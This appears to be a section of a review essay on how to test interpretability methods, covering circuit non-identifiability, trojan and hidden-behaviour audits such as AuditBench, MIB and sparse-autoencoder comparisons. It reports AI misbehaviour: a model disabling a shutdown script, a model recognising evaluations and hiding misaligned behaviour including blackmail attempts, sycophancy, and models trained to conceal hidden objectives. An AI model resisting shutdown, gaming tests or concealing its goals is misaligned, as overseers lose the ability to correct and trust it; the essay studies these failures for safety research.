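Unlike the salmon, which is a case of estimation error, incompatible circuits that pass the same test are a case of non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues consider the most fundamental of the four. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence fits it and no other. Méloux and colleagues show how a circuit can be non-identifiable in a model with just two internal units, *A* and *B*. Each unit copies the input *X*, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every unit outside it to 0.

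| Circuit | Reproduces the normal output? | Predicts the effect of setting *A* to 1? | Predicts the effect of setting *B* to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | No | No | No |
| *A* only | Yes | Yes | No |
| *B* only | Yes | No | Yes |
| *A* and *B* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The standard test gives the last three circuits perfect scores. Neither more data nor a statistical correction would separate them, because none of the scores is due to chance. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct answer, which includes both *A* and *B*, and leaves a tie between *A* alone and *B* alone. No preference for simplicity can break that tie, because the two units are identical.

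Further experiments can distinguish the two circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets *A* to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* wrongly predicts 0 because it doesn't include *A*. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way. The first test therefore could not identify the right answer, even though there was one.

Real networks also have redundant parts, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues call this an open problem. Until someone solves it, they want researchers to report every explanation that fits rather than pick one.

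### What better reporting would catch

Méloux and colleagues also recommend null tests, which means running the same analysis where there is nothing to find, although they consider ruling out dead salmon a low bar. Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps in 2018, and others have since trained SAEs with random parts. Méloux and colleagues turn it into a significance test. If *k* out of *B* randomised networks score at least as well as the real one, then

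*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

so 20 randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the real one.

The result of a comparison with a randomised model depends on which parts are randomised. Méloux and colleagues tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. A probe on its word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, so comparing the later layers with guessing would have attributed to them information that was already in the input. They therefore randomised only the layers after the embeddings. By the final layers, the real model did significantly better than these randomised versions, which is good evidence that training those layers added something.

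A null test detects findings that come from the input or the method, but it doesn't detect non-identifiability, because a circuit with only *A* would easily outperform a random one. Mahale's circuits were also more stable than random circuits of equal size, but they still led to contradictory claims.

Preregistration prevents researchers from trying many settings and reporting only the best result. It doesn't make the chosen settings right, and the analysis can still produce just one of many circuits that fit. It can also commit researchers to reporting a misleading number. Mahale had predicted that claims would differ more often than the circuits' answers to individual examples, by at least 10 percentage points. The overall gap was 33 points, so the prediction succeeded. But at six of the ten circuit sizes the gap was less than 10 points, and at five of those it was negative. Mahale reported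 both results, but a reader who saw only the overall gap would have been misled about most of the circuit sizes.

Mahale ran many specifications and reported how often each claim appeared. This catches claims that depend on the analyst's settings but misses errors that all the settings share. If every specification used the lenient test that keeps extra connections, they could all produce the same circuit even though it doesn't work by itself. A company would also choose which specifications to include, so someone else would have to check the list.

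Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state what they are taking for granted. A paper would have to:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
2. name the method that supports the claim
3. list the assumptions behind it
4. test each main assumption, or say what would count against it
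5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

One assumption about the circuit with Mary and John is that it includes every path that contributes to the answer. Another is that replacing activations doesn't switch on paths that are normally inactive.

Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person rated them, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. In a follow-up, two people rated 30 papers and again found no such section, but this isn't evidence about the main text, where such a section would be, because they saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year.

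Stating assumptions would expose claims that go beyond the evidence. If researchers wrote "we assume there is no second path" when describing a circuit, a reviewer would know what to ask them to test. The rule wouldn't catch a false assumption that sounds reasonable, or one nobody has thought of. Lin and Liu also recognise that researchers might copy a standard paragraph into every paper.

Other researchers often find these problems only after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points to the two conflicting accounts of how networks learn group operations, both of which had passed peer review. The paper proposes a shared website where people could post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. Researchers would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. The site would also record which claims depend on which assumptions.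 If someone disproved an assumption, the site would alert everyone following a claim that relied on it.

This would help most with knowledge that already exists but is hard to find, such as a failed replication mentioned only in a chat group. It would not help with claims that nobody checks, and researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications would change that, but they have not yet tested the site or recruited any users. Researchers also can't use discussion to choose between explanations that fit all the existing evidence equally well, and for the group operations they needed a new study to do so.

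## Does testing explanations on practical tasks avoid these problems?

When two circuits fit the same evidence, an engineer could ask whether either helps anyone repair the model, without deciding which one is right. Räuker and colleagues favoured this standard in 2022, and it resembles the application-grounded evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed earlier. This standard requires tasks whose results researchers can check without judging the explanation itself. For example, researchers can plant a flaw in a model, so that they know the right answer, and test whether an interpretability tool helps people find it.

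### Hidden triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve flaws, called trojans, in a classifier trained on ImageNet. Each trojan made the classifier give a specific wrong label when a picture contained a specific trigger. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole photograph. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which often made the classifier answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test pictures, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

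The researchers tested nine methods that generate pictures of whatever makes a classifier choose a given label. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that only about 43% had recognised it (0.43 + 0.57/8 ≈ 0.50). None of the methods revealed the styles. Showing the pictures from all nine methods together gave the best average, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

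Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on the easier task of marking where the patch was in images that already contained it. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

This design avoids several of these problems. An attractive picture of the wrong thing leads people to choose the wrong answer, and every trojan counts towards the average, so a method can't score well with only one good example. The three best methods were an earlier method of Casper's and two new ones based on it, but the multiple-choice format left the researchers little room to favour them in the scoring.

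It is also an easy test in some ways. Someone debugging a real classifier doesn't get a list of eight possible causes that includes the right one. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than natural bugs. If so, a tool that finds trojans may still miss natural bugs, and one that misses trojans will probably miss natural bugs too.

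### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers have since applied this kind of test to language models. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who didn't know the objective, and three of them found it. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent instead of human teams and gives it 56 purpose-built models to investigate.

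They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to programming problems. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways. One was more effective because it also penalised confessions.

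The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and sometimes had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them to be right. These are some of the averages over 16 runs per model:

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
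| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many prompts for the model to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to continue as if it were the user | No | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the answer already written | No | 51.6% |
| Reports from another automated auditor, Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

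Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. SAEs made little difference overall, but they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified it in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 of 16 without. However, the agent identified it in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools, and the model was one of the twelve that the researchers had used while developing their tools.

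A tool can also supply good evidence that the agent fails to use. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and think it may narrow as agents improve. For now, a low score could be due to either the tool or the agent.

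Developers would also want to know how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure them. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and the audit never raises false alarms. If it catches 58% of flaws, finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to about 10%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would lower the chance only to about 16%. Real audits also raise false alarms, which AuditBench doesn't penalise. An agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones gets full credit, but a developer would have to investigate all ten.

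Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. In their tests, continuing plain text worked especially well on models that had learned a behaviour from documents, reaching 86.6% on the easier ones, presumably because they had learned it in that format. A developer who picked the tool with the best score might therefore be picking one that detects how the flaw was planted. AuditBench uses several training methods, which makes this easier to notice.

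### MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that is further from everyday engineering but compares more kinds of interpretability method. It holds fixed the tasks, the models and the prompts that supply replacement activations, which removes many of the choices that made earlier circuit scores hard to compare.

One half of MIB tests methods for finding circuits. For a circuit containing a share *k* of the model's connections, faithfulness is

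*f*(*k*) = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit)]

where *m* is a difference between the logits of two answers. The circuit matches the full model when *f* = 1. Since any single size would be arbitrary, Mueller and colleagues measure *f* at ten sizes and estimate the average distance from 1:

distance = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, for *k* from 0 to 1

They also trained one small model to contain a known circuit for the task with Mary and John. For that model they could measure how often a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are some of the results for that task:

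| How the method chooses connections | Finding the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance in Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learns which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Replaces one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
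| Compares the signals at both ends of a connection | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Replacing one connection at a time gave the smallest distance in GPT-2 small but did worse than chance at finding the known circuit. Comparing signals matched one of the best methods at finding the known circuit but had a large distance in the other two models. The columns describe different models, so a method could work better on some than on others, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the slow one-at-a-time method. Still, a small distance in an ordinary model is weak evidence that a method has found the true circuit. Fixing the test also doesn't prevent two incompatible circuits from both passing it.

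The other half of MIB tests whether a method can locate a particular concept in a model's activations. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If a researcher replaces only the activity that represents the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such replacements that have the predicted effect. These are averages over the layers of Gemma 2 2B:

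| Concept | Directions trained for the concept | Neurons | SAE latents | All the activations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's country | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Whether to carry a one | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

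The first method has an advantage because it trains its directions to maximise this score. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is fairer because the researchers selected both in the same way. In that comparison, the latents did no better.

In the last row, every method scores at about chance level. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not carry ones, or may represent the carry in a form these methods can't find. A low score can therefore mean that the method is bad or that the researchers' idea of how the model works is wrong.

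Later entries to a public competition improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods helped most with circuits, and non-linear methods substantially improved the search for concepts. MIB keeps part of its test data private, which makes it harder to tune a method to particular examples. The better scores for concepts should still be treated with some caution, because a more flexible method may also produce the predicted answers in a model that doesn't use the concept. Running the method on a model with random weights would help check this.

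### SAEs against simpler tools

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would make language models easier to monitor and control. Several teams tested this in 2025 by comparing SAEs with tools that need less compute on the same task. Unlike most of SAEBench, these comparisons measure something people might want even if they had no interest in SAEs.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained some probes directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and others on the SAE latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then compared two imagined practitioners, one with SAE probes among the available methods and one without. Each practitioner tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and uses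 it on new data.

With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. Average performance fell slightly, presumably because some of those probes had scored best on the validation data by luck.

SAEs had seemed more promising for difficult data, where a small set of meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning irrelevant details. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes with as few as two training examples, with very uneven numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, and with up to half the labels flipped at random. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions. They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data, for example when the text was in another language. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong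 alternative.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results in March 2025. They trained probes to recognise when a user wants to do harm, even if the request uses a jailbreak, and tested them on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking only how many words a dangerous instruction contained. On the new data, an ordinary probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

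The SAE also helped the researchers find a flaw in the training data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed this because a latent for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the others so well. They corrected the data before the final comparison, and the correction helped the ordinary probe too. The result therefore understates what the SAE contributed, although Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without it, given more time.

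Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether tools can detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. They sampled 500 concepts for each task from descriptions of SAE latents. To steer Gemma 2 towards the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, one can strengthen the matching latent. A simpler way is to collect texts with and without the concept and add the direction

*d* = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

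to the model's activations. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is low if any part is low. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while a response that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" may get 2 for the concept but will score 0 overall if it gets 0 for fluency.

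Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The difference of averages beat SAEs at both steering and detection. Part of its lead in detection could come from the data. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a tool trained on them could learn to recognise which model wrote a text. SAEs were not trained on these texts. But the test set also included difficult texts that GPT-4o mini had written without the concept, which should have limited this advantage.

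A poor description can also make an SAE look worse than it is, because the latent may represent something other than the concept described. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose and describe the latents, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, on AxBench. The original test therefore measured the descriptions as well as the SAE. But people who already have labelled examples of a concept can use the simpler tools, so this result is weaker support for SAEs when the main reason to use them is to find concepts without labels.

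Smith and colleagues avoided drawing strong conclusions from one task, since it might have suited SAEs badly. But their team gave SAE research a lower priority because of this result and the other negative ones. They argued that if SAEs were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made these results part of a broader strategy. The company's interpretability team gave up its earlier ambition of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now starts from a "North Star", a stated goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and measures progress on a proxy task that can be done with today's models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, for example, the proxy task might be to suppress this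 behaviour in a current model. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal.

The team regret spending much of 2024 judging SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what an SAE with that error could do. The team say they learned far more from practical tasks. They also advise researchers to try the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

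Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time in the company's usual tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations related to being evaluated. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

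However, the 8% can't be checked against a known answer. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such a direction could contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might create the behaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts that this happened. Lindsey's team also found directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it more likely to attempt blackmail. A researcher who searched for the direction that produced the most blackmail would eventually find one, whether or not it had anything to do with recognising tests.

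Google DeepMind's essay mentions Goodhart's law. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The DeepMind team advise researchers to keep asking how their proxy could fail to track the goal, to test on different data and to replace the proxy if it stops tracking the goal. They also apply this to the 2025 test with the hidden objective. The teams in that test had received training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the task amounted to a clever text search, which might not work on a real case.

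### Objections to the pragmatic vision

Critics in 2026 accepted the advice about Goodhart's law but found it incomplete, because it doesn't specify who should check a proxy, how often or by what method. A proxy can stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. This happened to the tests of Sonnet 4.5, which had begun to measure how well the model recognised tests. Anthropic's researchers noticed because the rate fell unexpectedly to zero. If it had fallen by a point or two with each new model, they might have mistaken the decline for progress. One partial safeguard is to keep a second test that nobody uses for choosing methods and check whether both scores still improve together.

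Another objection is that constant comparison with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, will lead researchers to abandon work that builds understanding. Researchers who study internals have to spend time and computing power on tools such as SAEs, then compete with people who only write prompts. If only the methods that win these comparisons are developed further, the field may end up with methods that raise scores without explaining anything. In AuditBench, the prompting tools clearly performed best. But prompting can only find a behaviour that appears in an output the auditor manages to elicit, so finding a better-hidden behaviour might require tools that currently perform worse.

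The objection is a good reason not to let a single comparison decide what gets funded, but a paper that claims its method is useful should still compare it with prompting. Google DeepMind's definition of a proxy task is also wider than the critics suggest. It includes any prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. Such predictions test understanding directly. However, the team asks for predictions about behaviour rather than latents, because other researchers can check a prediction about behaviour without first accepting that a latent's description is correct.

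A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to its emphasis on impact. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and the commenter feared that planning for impact steers people away from important discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The Google DeepMind team concedes that basic science might produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want some researchers to pursue it, but they expect that too many already do because they enjoy it.

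### Potts's defence

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher and co-author of AxBench, answers more general doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025). He argues that networks are not too complex to understand, because people designed and built them, which should make them easier to study than the living organisms biologists already study. He also argues that AI needs theory as well as engineering, just as structural engineers need models of wind. Finally, he rejects the claim that interpretability has never improved AI. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for explaining image classifiers to build one of the best classifiers of its time, and the discovery of the components that continue repeated sequences later led to better designs for language models.

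These examples show that interpretability can help, but not how often, because Potts picked them for being successes. He also counts informal studies of how networks behave as interpretability. By that definition, almost any improvement that began with someone looking closely at a network would qualify, and sceptics of SAEs or circuits could accept all his examples without changing their minds.

Potts is more doubtful about interpretability's value for safety. In 2025, GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals warned of the problem or helped fix it. Potts writes that he still has no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing for now and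 invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually. The work on Sonnet 4.5 later that year may be the success story he lacked, since a behavioural test had failed and researchers used the model's internals to get more information from the test.

### Which problems remain

Practical tests greatly reduce the reward for explanations that merely sound good. They also make failures harder to hide, if researchers report every case. But researchers still choose the tasks. Without saying anything inaccurate, a supporter of SAEs could report that they help people find errors in data, while a critic could report their weaker results on steering and probing. Results also depend on how hard researchers try to improve the simpler methods they compare SAEs with, as Kantamneni and colleagues found, and on the skill of whoever uses the tool.

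Success on a task also doesn't show that an explanation is true. Suppose a generated picture leads people to conclude that shiny metal prongs trigger the label "cicada". They will choose "fork" from the eight options and get full marks, although the classifier might be responding to something else about forks, such as the plates and food around them. In that case, an engineer who tried to fix the problem by removing shiny objects from the training pictures would probably fail. Testing the repair as well would expose the mistake, but researchers can't plan a test for every way someone might later use an explanation.

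Natural flaws would be a more realistic test than planted ones. The question marks in Smith's data were a small natural flaw. An SAE helped to reveal them, and the researchers could confirm the flaw by reading the prompts. But they couldn't calculate a success rate without knowing how many flaws the SAE had missed, and nobody has a complete list of the natural flaws in a dataset or model.
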